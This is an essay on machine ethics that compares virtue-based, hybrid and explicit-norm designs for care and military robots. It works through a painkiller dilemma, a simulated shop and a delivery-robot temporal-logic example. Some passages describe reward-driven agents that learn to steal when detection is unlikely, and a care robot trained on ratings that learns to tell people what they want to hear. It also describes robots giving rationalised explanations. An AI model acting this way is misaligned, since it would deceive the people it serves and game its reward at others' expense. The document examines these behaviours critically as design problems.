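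In their book, Wallach and Allen rate machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. A machine has more autonomy the more it does without human oversight, and more sensitivity the better it detects and responds to what matters morally. The coded lock on the care home's medicine cabinet scores low on both. Wallach and Allen aimed for functional morality, which lies between such devices and the full moral agency of an adult human, though Allen says they did not intend sharp boundaries. He thought autonomy was rising while few engineers worked on sensitivity. A robot that patrolled the care home alone at night but could not tell a resident in pain from one asleep would have autonomy without sensitivity.

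### Why neither approach was enough

Three years after *Artificial Morality*, Wallach, Allen and Smit (2008) returned to the two approaches in *Machine morality*. They saw advantages in top-down design, because anyone can read the machine's ethical commitments in its rules, and the same rules can explain its decisions. But Allen says it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply unambiguously in all circumstances. In a lecture, Wallach (2007) also called the frame problem perhaps the biggest issue for every top-down theory, because a machine would need a great deal of knowledge about people and the effects of its actions before it could decide.

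Lin and colleagues, whose chapter on programming morality draws on *Moral Machines*, trace bottom-up design to engineers' tinkering, evolution and the way children learn. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers simulate a child's mind and then educate it, which might be easier than simulating an adult's. A care robot built this way would need a great many conversations, and somebody to tell it which ones had gone well, to learn tact without a definition. It could then respond to situations that its designers had never considered.

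But such systems work best when they have one clear goal. A care robot has to look after a resident's health, comfort and right to refuse treatment, and it may be unclear which of these its choices should be judged by as circumstances change. Allen shares Arkin's worry that it is hard to tell why a complex trained system did what it did. Lin and colleagues thought the learning techniques of 2008 were too rudimentary for a moral education. That judgement predates deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks on which most current AI depends.

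Allen begins his case for combining the approaches by arguing that no agent can compute all the consequences of an action before it acts, so it must already be disposed to react acceptably. Suppose a robot needs a tool to carry out an instruction. Its builders can't just tell it never to borrow one without asking, since borrowing without asking is sometimes fine and may even be obligatory. But the robot also shouldn't disregard everyone except the person who gave the order. Allen thinks training is the best way to give it this sensitivity to context. He also wants the robot to judge what happened against principles afterward and adjust its future reactions. In his view, duties, consequences and dispositions all matter, and none always takes priority over the others.

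### An honest care robot, built three ways

Virtue was Wallach and Allen's main example of a hybrid, since people can state it but seem to learn it by practice. A ward sister can explain honesty and patience to a trainee nurse in ten minutes, but the trainee may need years of practice to know what they require in a particular case. Allen applies the label cautiously, calling the approach virtue-based because it has "some things in common with Aristotle's ethics".

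The headings of their chapter *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* list top-down, connectionist (neural network) and hybrid routes. One case can show how they differ. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council, Wallach asks what a care robot should do when an elderly person rejects the medicine it has brought. Suppose a resident asks whether her evening tablet is the one that made her dizzy last week. It is, and if the robot tells her so, she will probably refuse it, though her physician thinks she needs it.

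To program honesty into the robot, engineers might start by forbidding it to state anything its records contradict. That rules out "No, this is a different one", but it allows "This is your usual evening tablet", which is true but will mislead the patient. If they also forbid the robot to create false beliefs, it has to predict what she will believe. They must then decide how much it should volunteer, such as whether to warn her that the dizziness may return.

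Choosing between virtues is harder still. Kindness might favour a soothing answer, while concern for her health might favour a persuasive one. Lin and colleagues see this as the challenge of the top-down route, in which the system has to determine which virtue a situation calls for and which action would express it. They add that virtuous motives in humans have an emotional grounding, so the designer may have to give the robot emotions or some mechanism that serves the same function. The engineers are then writing rules again, under the names of virtues, and they face the same two objections as before.

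**Training a network.** A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal of its own. To train the network, engineers show it examples and adjust the weights whenever its output is wrong. In the simplest case, with one layer, the adjustment is:

change in weight = η × (target − output) × input

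η is a small number that sets the size of each step. Let the output stand for how strongly the network favours a plain answer, and let an input of 1 mean that the resident has asked a direct question. If the output is 0.4, the trainers wanted 1, and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06. The network will then favour a plain answer slightly more the next time the resident asks a direct question. In networks with hidden layers between input and output, back-propagation passes the error backwards to adjust the earlier weights too.

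Wallach and Allen took an interest in such networks because several philosophers had noticed that this process resembles Aristotle's account of how people become good. DeMoss develops the comparison in detail in *Aristotle, Connectionism, and the Morally Excellent Brain* (1998). Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts. Parents tell a child to give back another child's ball or let that child have a turn, often without saying why, and the child gradually works out what fairness is. DeMoss treats these commands as a training set. Networks trained on faces do something similar when they learn to sort male from female faces by their similarity to a typical example of each, without being given a definition. On his view, the same training gives the child both the habit of acting fairly and the concept of fairness.

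The parallel has three parts, which carry over to the care robot as follows:

| Aristotle, as DeMoss reads him | Neural network | Care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Habit supplies particular things to do | Training examples | Conversations that trainers have approved or corrected |
| Induction leads from these to a general end | The hidden layers group similar cases | A category of honest replies |
| Practical insight (*nous*) shows that an act serves the end | The network responds to a new case by its likeness to old ones | It treats "your usual evening tablet" as a kind of deception |

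DeMoss was defending a claim about human brains, and he did not train a network on moral cases. One of his examples suggests that training may not be enough. A student who has been reading about animal rights for an ethics course reaches for a ham sandwich and hesitates, because the suffering of pigs has come to seem like the suffering of people. DeMoss presents this as a network extending a category to a new case, but the explicit arguments the student read also helped to extend it.

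Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, reject the parallel altogether. They argue that practical wisdom, the judgement that Aristotle thought virtue requires, depends neither on rules nor on generalisation. If they are right, a network that generalises from examples lacks practical wisdom, and adding rules will not supply it. This is a serious objection to calling the robot virtuous in Aristotle's sense. It is a weaker objection to Wallach and Allen's practical aim, since they asked only for machines that act as if they were moral agents.

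She might mind if the training went wrong. If residents rated the robot's answers and preferred reassurance, the same formula for adjusting weights would teach the robot to tell people what they want to hear. The staff may not notice, because the network cannot explain its replies.

Wallach and Allen's third route keeps the trained network and adds a stated description of the virtue to evaluate and explain the network's behaviour. In the care home, the network might produce "This is your usual evening tablet". The resident takes it, feels dizzy and complains that the robot tricked her. The robot compares its reply with the description of honesty, finds that the reply created a false belief, and adds the conversation to its training set with a better answer. It can also tell the staff what was wrong with the original reply.

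Allen defended this use of principles in an online exchange with Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher best known for particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on general principles. Dancy objected that a machine needs to pick the appropriate response in situations that differ subtly, and that it need not follow principles to do so. He thought connectionist machines might learn this from cases, as children do. Engineers might even copy what one machine had learned to another, which isn't possible with children. Allen, in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), agreed with much of this. He suggested that ethical theories may mainly show the dimensions on which people can judge an act afterwards, and that a principle need not be an active reason at the moment of decision. A consideration that mattered in one case might matter in the next, so it is worth checking.

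The robot's explanation may be a rationalisation if the network's weights produced the reply and the description of honesty came in only afterwards. The robot could truthfully call the reply honest even though honesty played no part in the choice. When habit and principle disagree, Allen says that a reflective agent should either retrain its reactions or reform its principles, and that no higher principle settles such conflicts. The robot therefore has no stated method for deciding whether the network's reply was dishonest or the description of honesty was too strict.

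When an interviewer asked Allen whether his evaluation system would resemble Arkin's ethical governor, he replied that it was closer to the ethical adaptor, because the governor works just before an action and his own evaluation comes after it. He saw considerable similarity between the two architectures, but said that Arkin treats the rules as known and fixed, while the hybrid may reinterpret or revise them. Evaluating after the action means learning from mistakes already made, which is tolerable when a misleading answer about a tablet does little harm and the staff can put it right, but with weapons the first mistake may be a massacre.

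### Emotion, social skill and a body

Wallach and Allen also thought a moral machine would need more than reasoning and habit. They used the term "supra-rational faculties" for capacities such as emotion, social skill, consciousness, having a body in the world, and a theory of mind (working out what others believe, want and feel). Ethicists tend to take these for granted because people have them, but a robot has only those that somebody builds into it.

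The argument for giving robots emotional and social skills is mostly that these skills provide information. A rule about honesty is useless to a robot that can't tell when a resident has misunderstood it, and she may show this by frowning rather than saying so. Allen says that a robot whose actions cause anger or sadness should re-evaluate those actions, but not always change them. A resident may be upset because the robot told her the truth. Allen also thought engineers could learn from studying which human signals dogs attend to. In his view, dogs are in some respects better than chimpanzees at social interaction with people.

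Allen discusses Kismet and Nexi, two MIT robots that display emotion, and warns that someone who sees a robot look sad in response to her own sad face may assume it has more empathy than it does. Wallach goes further in his Carnegie Council talk, saying that robots should not feign empathy when they cannot feel what another person feels. Applying this rule to a care robot's expressions is awkward for designers, because a sympathetic face may also make the robot easier for residents to deal with.

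### From perception to decision in LIDA

Most of this was a list of requirements. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), which Wallach and Allen published with Stan Franklin a year after *Moral Machines*, gives the fullest account of how a machine might meet them. It shows how LIDA, a model of human cognition from Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, might make moral decisions. The group had developed LIDA from IDA, a working program that found new postings for US sailors.

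LIDA puts into computational form the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, on which many unconscious processes compete for attention and the winner's information goes out to all the others. The model runs in short cycles:

1. Sensors deliver data, in which perceptual memory recognises objects, situations and feelings.
2. A workspace combines these with related memories into a model of what is going on.
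3. Small programs called attention codelets pick out parts of that model, and the parts compete.
4. The system broadcasts the winning part to all its modules. Wallach and colleagues count this information as conscious, at least in a functional sense.
5. Procedural memory, which stores actions together with their contexts and likely results, offers actions that fit. The system selects one and carries it out.

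Wallach and colleagues suppose that people go through five to ten such cycles a second. Feelings influence each stage. Every feeling has a positive or negative value, and a strong feeling makes the agent more likely to notice whatever it is attached to and to choose some actions over others. At first, an agent's values are just these links between feelings and things. They can be bad values, as when an agent links a negative feeling to anyone outside its own group and becomes prejudiced.

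On this account, most moral choices take a single cycle and involve no deliberation, but an unfamiliar situation takes longer. Wallach and colleagues imagine an employee who wants to copy the company's Photoshop software onto a computer at home. A codelet called a proposer brings the idea to attention, which starts a timer. The idea of copying is now in the workspace, and the agent's memory associates it with stealing, so the rule against stealing comes up too. An objector codelet brings "that would be stealing" to attention, and the timer stops and resets. A supporter codelet then brings up the point that most of the work would be for the company, and the timer starts again. If it runs out with no further objection, the agent will normally copy the software.

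Proposers, objectors and supporters weaken each time they win attention, and the timer gets shorter with each restart, which keeps the argument from going on for ever. After the agent acts, another codelet compares the expected result with the actual one, and this comparison makes the agent more or less likely to make the same choice in future.

In LIDA, a rule can also become a habit. If the agent applies the rule against stealing to software often enough, it may form a new category, roughly "don't copy software without a licence", and link it to negative feelings. The category then becomes part of how the agent perceives the situation and stops proposers from raising the idea of copying. The child in DeMoss's example moves from particular acts to a principle, while this agent moves from a principle to a habit, so a hybrid machine might learn in both directions.

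In Arkin's governor, a single applicable prohibition blocks an attack however strong the case for it, whereas LIDA weighs a prohibition against other considerations, often under time pressure. Wallach and colleagues expect strongly activated rules to outlast weak proposals and force the agent to think of better ones, but they also say that strong proposals will eventually prevail over weak objections, and that a deadline may force a decision while objections remain. A rule's strength depends largely on how often the agent has attended to it and on the feelings attached to it, which may be a poor guide to its moral importance. People may well decide this way, but it doesn't follow that anyone should build a machine that does.

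Wallach and colleagues admit that LIDA is "morally neutral" and that a LIDA-based agent might act on strong impulses without considering anyone else. By 2010 Franklin's group had built only parts of the model. The model had no theory of mind, and nobody had designed the codelets that would detect morally relevant information, such as the facial expression of a person affected by the agent's action. Wallach and colleagues had no test results to report, and said that only building the full system could show whether it had the moral acumen required.

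### A virtuous robot for the Navy

Lin, Bekey and Abney tried to apply the idea to military robots in their 2008 report for the US Office of Naval Research. They considered friendliness theory, under which engineers would make a machine basically altruistic and let it learn how to be altruistic well. But armed forces want a robot that is fierce to enemies, helpful to allies and able to tell them apart reliably, even in situations its programmers did not foresee. Virtue ethics seemed to fit because a soldier's virtues differ from an auditor's. Lin and colleagues also thought a settled character would give officers some assurance of how the robot would perform.

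They rejected deontology for these robots, partly because rigid rules can lead to terrible results in unforeseen circumstances. Another argument, which they called apparently conclusive, was that Kant's moral agent is autonomous, whereas a military robot must take its goals from a commander and can choose only the means. For a deontologist, then, the robot has no ethics of its own, and every question about its ethics is a question about the commander's.

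Lin and colleagues recommended that, for the foreseeable future, robots have a "virtuous partial character" and be sent only into situations where that character can function properly. A military robot would obey the programmed laws of war and rules of engagement "as a proxy for a full-fledged morality". They can call this virtue because they regard a professional code as a list of a role's virtues rather than a list of rules.

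Such a robot would probably behave like Arkin's. Both would be programmed with the same laws and would work only within limits that humans set. Lin and colleagues also take their standard of success from Arkin. The robot must be better than human soldiers at avoiding unlawful acts, but it doesn't have to be perfect. They specified no mechanism, and Arkin's ethical governor is an obvious candidate because a robot with it would meet their near-term recommendation.

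Their objections to deontology also apply to their own proposal. A robot that steadfastly obeys programmed law is as rigid as any rule-follower when something unforeseen happens. It is no freer to choose its goals than the robot they thought Kant's theory could not accommodate. Officers could rely on it because its code is fixed, which has little to do with character.

The two projects differed mainly in their plans for machine learning. Arkin deliberately kept it out of his military system, while Lin and colleagues wanted to include it eventually and rely on obedience to the law until engineers could manage more. Arkin's caution seems better founded. The training examples would have to come from simulated or real battles, and neither is an obvious place to let a robot learn by trial and error whom to kill.

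### Embodied virtue, and how much they claimed

Wallach returned to virtue a decade later with the philosopher Shannon Vallor. By then many AI researchers had taken up "value alignment", the project of making AI systems act according to human values. Wallach recalls in his Carnegie Council talk that when he first heard the computer scientist Stuart Russell use the term, he told Russell it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine morality. Wallach says that in Russell's early version, machines would learn human values by observing human behaviour.

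Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines*, object to the concepts value alignment tends to use, such as utility functions, preferences and system goals. These concepts suit computers but have no ethical significance in themselves. A utility function can represent a torturer's preferences as easily as a nurse's. They argue that people can be assured that human-level or superintelligent AI is safe and beneficial only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character. They also argue that this is a better long-term goal for safety research than value alignment.

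This requires much more than machines that act as if they were moral agents. It also makes Groff and Symons's objection harder to dismiss. If a machine cannot have practical wisdom, and virtue requires it, then Wallach and Vallor have set a condition for safe superintelligence that no machine can meet. Whether the condition can be met therefore depends largely on the words "something like", and on whether a trained and self-correcting disposition would be close enough.

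Wallach and Allen's earlier claims were far more tentative. The Navy report describes the idea that neural networks might help with moral reasoning as "an intriguing possibility", and the LIDA paper states that no existing computer system could make sophisticated moral decisions. Others have since proposed virtue ethics for artificial moral agents, as Stenseke notes, but Wallach and Allen offered no working example. Allen told his interviewer that the project perhaps "really does slide down the slope into science fiction" when it comes to a machine that can retrain its own reactions or reform its own principles. He was more confident that partial measures were worth trying. He wrote to Dancy that even if engineers should not aim for full moral agency, he would need a much more detailed case about the risks to be convinced that they should not attempt something more limited.

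## Scheutz and Arnold: explicit norms instead of a virtuous robot

Scheutz and Arnold place their proposal close to the hybrid approach of *Artificial Morality*, but they see no use in trying to give a robot a good character. In *Feats without Heroes*, they write that speaking of "virtues inherent in the robot" takes the discussion "in the wrong direction". They argue that designers should instead ask what the best action is in a given situation and how a robot could arrive at it.

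### Why the robot need not be a hero

One practical reason is that engineers can observe an action, judge it and change the program that led to it, whereas nobody knows how to identify a robot's will, let alone assess its purity as a Kantian would want to. Labels for the robot itself also tend to backfire. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson proposed thinking of robots as slaves, so that people would put human beings first. Scheutz and Arnold reply that the word "slave" may make people more sympathetic to robots, because humans have a long and tragic history of denying one another's humanity.

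Another reason is that we call an act "heroic" partly because of what the person risks or sacrifices. Scheutz and Arnold imagine a robot repairing a road with a jackhammer when a child runs out after a ball, in front of a car that cannot stop in time. A human worker who put her body in front of the car would be a hero, though people might regret her choice if she had a family to support. A robot feels no pain and has no dependants, so blocking the car, or detaching a limb to use as a tool, might be simply correct rather than heroic. Admiring the robot could even be dangerous if it led people to imitate it. In another of their cases, a robot jumps on to a subway track to lift a fallen passenger clear of a train, and it would be better if no bystanders did the same.

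Scheutz and Arnold judge actions by their reasons as well as their results. Their stated goal is "the best action for the best reason", and a virtue ethicist could point out that this is half of Aristotle's view. Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from doing it as a just person would, and the person's reasons are a large part of the difference. Scheutz and Arnold share his concern with reasons but don't require that those reasons come from a settled character.

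### The painkiller case in norms

The robot needs its reasons in a form it can compute with. Scheutz and Arnold propose that a norm should link a context C to an obligation O or a permission P, which applies either to an action α or to a state of affairs σ:

C → (¬){O, P}{α, σ}

The braces mean "choose one", and the negation sign is optional. Two norms cover most of the painkiller case:

1. The physician has not consented → ¬P(dispense the painkiller)
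2. The resident is in severe pain → O(the resident's pain is relieved)

The first norm is about an action and the second about a state, which a robot can often reach in several ways. It might help the resident into a more comfortable position, or talk to her until the worst has passed. If either works, the robot satisfies both norms. The norms conflict only if nothing except the drug will relieve her.

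A robot with a fixed prohibition has only the first norm. It keeps the cabinet shut without weighing the resident's pain, because its program contains nothing about pain. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes what happens when engineers try to patch such a robot. They start by checking each action against a list of forbidden ones. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so they add inaction to the list. In some situations every option is now on the list, so the engineers let the robot choose whichever one its ordinary calculation rates highest. But that calculation may be mostly about time and energy, which are poor guides to which option does the least harm.

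A trained disposition could do better. Scheutz suggests that a human carer's choice would depend on how bad the pain was, how much empathy she had, whether she was willing to ignore strict orders and whether she could justify herself to the supervisor afterwards. A network trained on the choices of good nurses might learn to respond to some of these factors. Suppose it hands over the pill, and the home then objects. The network may have treated the pain as more important than the missing consent, or it may have failed to detect that consent was missing. These faults need different repairs, but the action looks the same in both cases.

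A robot with both norms can at least identify the conflict. In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), Scheutz and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, described an earlier version of the case, in which a home-care robot cannot reach its supervisor because the wireless connection is down. They define a moral dilemma as two obligations, O A and O B, that the robot cannot physically meet together, written ¬◇(A ∧ B). In this case, A is giving the drug and B is not giving it.

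Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot might resolve the conflict with Kant's principle that "ought implies can". By this principle, the robot has a duty to get permission only if it can get it, and it can't while the connection is down. So it can drop that duty, and they say it can then also drop the ban on giving the drug without permission. It would record this reasoning and later use it to justify itself to the supervisor.

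The last step does not follow. The robot cannot get permission, but it can leave the drug where it is, so "ought implies can" gives it no reason to drop the ban. The principle shows only that the robot cannot be bound by both duties, and does not settle which one it should drop. The argument is even weaker in the 2016 version, where the physician will be back in two hours, so consent is only delayed.

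Scheutz and Malle had also begun to change DIARC, the control software of Scheutz's laboratory. Before each step of a plan, the program checks whether the action is on a list of impermissible ones, which can vary with the context. If it is, the program looks for a permissible alternative and, if necessary, a whole new plan. If it finds neither, it runs a "moral reasoner" to determine whether refraining would be morally worse than going ahead. An action allowed this way stays on the list, so the robot's records show that it did something forbidden and why. This handles exceptions better than deleting the rule would, but Scheutz and Malle don't describe the moral reasoner any further, and in the painkiller case it would have to make the whole decision.

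### Against the moral Turing test

Designers who care about a machine's reasons need a way to check them. In 2000, Allen and two colleagues proposed one, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge discusses moral questions with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Allen and his colleagues included cautions, but people building moral machines continued to refer to the test, and in 2016 Arnold and Scheutz argued against using it at all.

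They object that the test rewards imitating good answers, which a machine can do without reasoning well. A care robot that withheld the painkiller might tell the judge it was worried about side effects, as a nurse might, even if side effects had played no part in its decision. Human behavior is also the wrong standard for a machine that can do more than people can. Most people on a subway platform would not jump down in front of a train, so a robot that imitated them would stay on the platform too, even if it could lift the passenger to safety.

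They propose verification instead of the test. Engineers would design a reasoning process that people can inspect, and establish beforehand that it reliably leads to the expected behaviour. This resembles Bringsjord's demand for proof and has a similar limit, because checking the robot's reasoning does not check what it perceives. Verification also works only if the reasons shown are the ones that produced the action, which is much harder to establish for a language model than for a program that looks up its norms.

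Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, also reject the test. They argue that it measures how well a machine talks about morality, while morality is mainly about what an agent does. *Feats without Heroes* also emphasizes action, but Arnold and Scheutz think that watching the robot act would not be enough either.

### When theft pays

By 2017 the main rival to explicit norms was inverse reinforcement learning. Russell and colleagues had suggested it as a way to align AI systems with human values, because explicit rules seemed too rigid for so many uses. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, replied that the technique is inadequate by itself. They liked its focus on behaviour, which avoids disputes about whether a machine is conscious. But people who judge an action also consider the agent's intentions and reasons, the norm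 it was following and what it would have done in other circumstances. Calling a nurse and holding a patient's hand are different behaviours that may fulfil the same norm, but a system that only copies what it has seen could not link the two.

They also gave two technical arguments, which are easier to test. The first uses a small simulated shop, where an agent with 50 dollars finds a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to it. The agent can buy the trinket, steal it, or leave with nothing. If caught stealing, it loses 100. The agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner, so it tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn the most reward.

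Arnold and colleagues say that the agent will steal if the chance of being caught is low enough, without working out how low. The threshold follows from their numbers. Let q be the probability that the shop catches a thief:

| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Buys the trinket | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Steals the trinket | 60 − 100q |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 |

Stealing beats buying when 60 − 100q > 30, which means q < 0.3, or fewer than three thieves caught in ten. If the shop catches one in twenty, stealing is worth 55 on average and buying only 30, and the fine would have to rise from 100 to 600 to make them equal. The trinket's value doesn't affect the comparison, because the agent gets the 60 either way.

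This assumes that a thief who is caught keeps the trinket, as the rewards in the paper imply. If the shop took it back, the expected reward for stealing would be 60 − 160q and the threshold would fall to just under 19%. If the agent could not afford the trinket, the threshold would rise to a 60% chance of being caught, because the only alternative to stealing would be leaving with nothing. The paper also subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward for each step it spends in the shop, which hardly changes these thresholds.

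A second machine now watches this agent and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what it values. It will conclude that one should walk out without paying. Arnold and colleagues admit that this is a problem for any machine that learns morality by observation. They object to inverse reinforcement learning in particular because its opacity makes the mistake hard to correct, for example by telling the machine that stealing is wrong. This is somewhat unfair, because the technique produces a reward function, and in a shop this small an engineer could read it and see the problem. In a realistic setting, though, the function might be unreadable, and even a readable one would contain only numbers, with nothing to mark theft as forbidden rather than just low in reward.

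Good demonstrators would not entirely solve the problem, because a learner sees only the situations its demonstrators get into. It can't safely explore the rest by trial and error, because it might stab someone before learning that it shouldn't. Arnold and colleagues observe that this is one reason people have norms. An agent can follow a norm against doing something that neither it nor anyone it has watched has ever tried.

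### A robot that forgets where it came from

The second argument concerns norms that involve a sequence of actions. Arnold and colleagues state it with three abstract states, but it is easier to follow with a delivery robot that moves between a kitchen and a ward, with a corridor in between. The robot has two norms:

- Whenever it is in the ward, it must next go to the corridor and then to the kitchen.
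- Whenever it is in the kitchen, it must next go to the corridor and then not back to the kitchen.

The robot should go back and forth between the ward and the kitchen, so if it enters the corridor from the ward, it should turn towards the kitchen, and vice versa. But suppose that the robot's description of its situation includes only "in the corridor". Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function over such descriptions, and mathematicians have proved that any such function can be maximised by a fixed policy. A fixed policy always takes the same action in the same state, so in the corridor it always turns the same way. This means that no reward function of this kind can make the correct behaviour uniquely best.

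Arnold and colleagues say that a fixed policy will fail half the time. Such a policy does disagree with the correct sequence of turns half the time, but a robot that followed it would fail more often, because it breaks a norm whenever it makes the same turn twice in a row. If it always turns towards the ward, it never reaches the kitchen and breaks the first norm on every trip. If it always turns towards the kitchen, it gets the first trip right and every later one wrong. A robot that chooses at random, turning towards the kitchen with probability x, makes the same turn twice in a row with probability x² + (1 − x)². The minimum is ½, when x is ½. A robot without memory can therefore do no better than fail half the time, and it achieves that only by choosing each turn with equal probability.

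The example works only if the robot's description of its current state leaves out where it has just been. Reinforcement learning normally relies on the Markov property, which means that the current state is all an agent needs to know. The two norms violate that property, because whether the robot is obeying them depends on where it came from. One extra piece of information, such as whether the robot is carrying an empty tray, would split the corridor into two states and solve the problem. Arnold and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that, to cover every conceivable norm, the robot would have to store its entire history. It would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from one occasion to another. Engineers could store only the morally relevant part of the history, but something other than inverse reinforcement learning would have to determine which part that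 was. The example is therefore a sound objection to using the standard technique alone, but it has less force against systems that have their own memory and can learn what to keep in it.

### Norms around a learner

Arnold and colleagues still want robots to learn. They write that "hard-coding morality", by which they mean a purely top-down approach, "will be intractable". Their hybrid combines explicit norms with reinforcement learning. It first finds the courses of action that satisfy the norms as far as possible, then picks the one with the most reward.

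They illustrate this with a robot on a grid of nine squares, two of which are goals. The goal in the upper left is easier to reach and may bring a larger reward, but a norm forbids the robot to enter it, so the robot learns the route to the other one. In the shop, a norm against leaving with unpaid goods would have a similar effect. The agent would buy the trinket and receive a reward of 30, however unlikely the shop was to catch a thief. Arkin's governor vetoes actions that other software proposes, whereas these norms shape what the robot learns to do.

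For norms about sequences, the hybrid uses temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With □ for "at every moment" and ○ for "at the next moment", the delivery robot's norms become:

- □(ward → O ○(corridor ∧ ○ kitchen))
- □(kitchen → O ○(corridor ∧ ○ ¬kitchen))

Planning programs that accept such formulas track the robot's progress on each one, which supplies the memory that the fixed policy lacked.

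Norms can still conflict, and the physical world is unpredictable. Kasenberg and Scheutz addressed both problems in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017). When their agent cannot obey every norm, it obeys as many of the important ones as it can and keeps the total severity of its violations as low as possible. They tested it in four scenarios with a simulated vacuum cleaner and found that it behaved reasonably in all of them, even after bad luck.

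Such a method needs numerical penalties, as a simplified version of the painkiller case shows. Suppose the care home sets the penalty for dispensing without consent at 5 and the penalty for severe pain at 2 an hour. If the physician will be away for two hours, the penalty is 4 for waiting and 5 for dispensing, so the robot waits. If she will be away for three hours, the penalty for waiting rises to 6, so the robot dispenses the painkiller. The robot can explain either decision exactly, but it can't explain it beyond the numbers that the home chose.

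*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper from Scheutz's laboratory, counts this ability to explain among the advantages of explicit norms. An agent that stores its norms can cite them even when they conflict. A learned policy contains only choices of action, so it cannot represent a conflict or give a genuine explanation of how it resolved one. This criticism holds for a policy on its own, but it would apply only partly to Wallach and Allen's third route, which adds a stated description of honesty to a trained network. Even then, the description might have played no part in the original choice.

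### Where the norms come from

People don't have to write all these norms by hand. Scheutz had already worked with colleagues on a program that translates spoken or written instructions into temporal logic, so a nurse could in principle tell the robot a new norm. Arnold and colleagues also suggest learning norms from observation by grammatical inference. A learning program receives records of behaviour, some marked acceptable and some not, and looks for a finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of states, that accepts the first group and rejects the second. The automaton then serves as the norm. Arnold and colleagues call this a challenging problem. The method is also as vulnerable to bad examples as inverse reinforcement learning. If records of shoplifting were marked acceptable, the automaton would permit shoplifting. Unlike with inverse reinforcement learning, however,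 people could find the faulty norm and replace it.

Scheutz has also worked with Malle on how humans manage the same task. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) proposed that people learn norms flexibly, store them in a structured form, activate them according to context and keep updating them. Malle later tested the claim about context with other colleagues at Brown. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. For each picture, they had a minute to list either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do.

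The researchers took the ten most common answers of each type for each of the eight places. Of the 80 things people were supposed to do, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. In a second experiment, 100 people judged whether given norms applied to a picture, and they were quicker to recognise the things one is supposed to do than the prohibitions. Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot must know what it is supposed to do wherever it is, since people will think of that first. A list of forbidden actions would leave out much of what they expect.

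The experiments also suggest why a robot can't learn norms just by watching people. In a community that keeps its norms, a robot would rarely see anyone break a prohibition, so it would have little evidence that the prohibition existed. Malle and colleagues therefore want to start with norms taken from such experiments, training manuals and interviews, and then have people correct the robot in a game where mistakes do no harm. In one correction they imagine, which would suit the care home, the teacher tells the robot that it needs the chief physician's permission when it picks up pain medication.

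In their scheme each norm also has a strength, from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest requirement, which teachers can adjust. A robot could break a moderate prohibition to meet a strong requirement, for example by lying to save a life, though it might have to consult a supervisor first if the norms involved were weaker than a set level. As of 2020, the model had not yet been fully tested. The experiments had covered libraries and beaches, where people mostly agree, but not what to do when two strong norms conflict.

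### Who chooses between the norms?

A virtue ethicist could accept most of this and still say that Scheutz and Arnold have left out the hardest part. *Feats without Heroes* concedes that its approach does not determine which norms a robot should have or which take priority. The painkiller case is difficult only because two reasonable norms conflict, and virtue ethicists think we need practical wisdom to decide between them. In the example with costs, somebody had to judge that a breach of consent is as bad as two and a half hours of severe pain. A good nurse might think that trade-off absurd for a frightened resident at the end of her life, and too generous for one with a history of addiction. If the home adds a norm for each of these cases, somebody still has to judge when each norm applies.

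*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes a related point about single norms. A program can check mechanically whether it has obeyed a rule against producing a certain output. But following a norm against asserting things without sufficient evidence requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and no finite list of rules covers every context. A virtue ethicist who wants to train that judgement into a network should be careful about relying on the paper, because its main conclusion is that systems built by optimisation, including today's language models, cannot be governed by norms at all.

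Arnold and Scheutz have since moved some way towards the objection. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), they argue that norms have implicit purposes and limits that competent people grasp without being told. They cite a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped on the sloped part of the kerb at a crossing, apparently to wait for the light, and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to get off the road. Waiting for the light is a good norm, but it isn't meant to stop anyone from getting off the road. They doubt that designers could capture this by adding more conditions to the norm. They also doubt that a robot could learn it from praise and blame alone, because these may not reveal the reason for a norm. They propose combining common-sense inference with learning from data, but present this as a research challenge and offer no working system.

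This "spirit of a norm" resembles what a virtue ethicist would call judgement. Arnold and Scheutz could answer that the judgement need not be in the robot. *Feats without Heroes* leaves questions of dignity and social benefit to wider policy debate, so people would settle the priorities before the robot started work. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz (2022) go further and argue that a robot's norms should depend partly on cues in its surroundings and on what it works out with the people around it, not only on representations inside the machine. They draw on the philosophical idea of the extended mind, on which a person's notebook can be part of her memory. For example, a care robot unsure whether a resident's pain counted as an emergency could ask the nurse on duty, and her answer would become part of how the norm applied.

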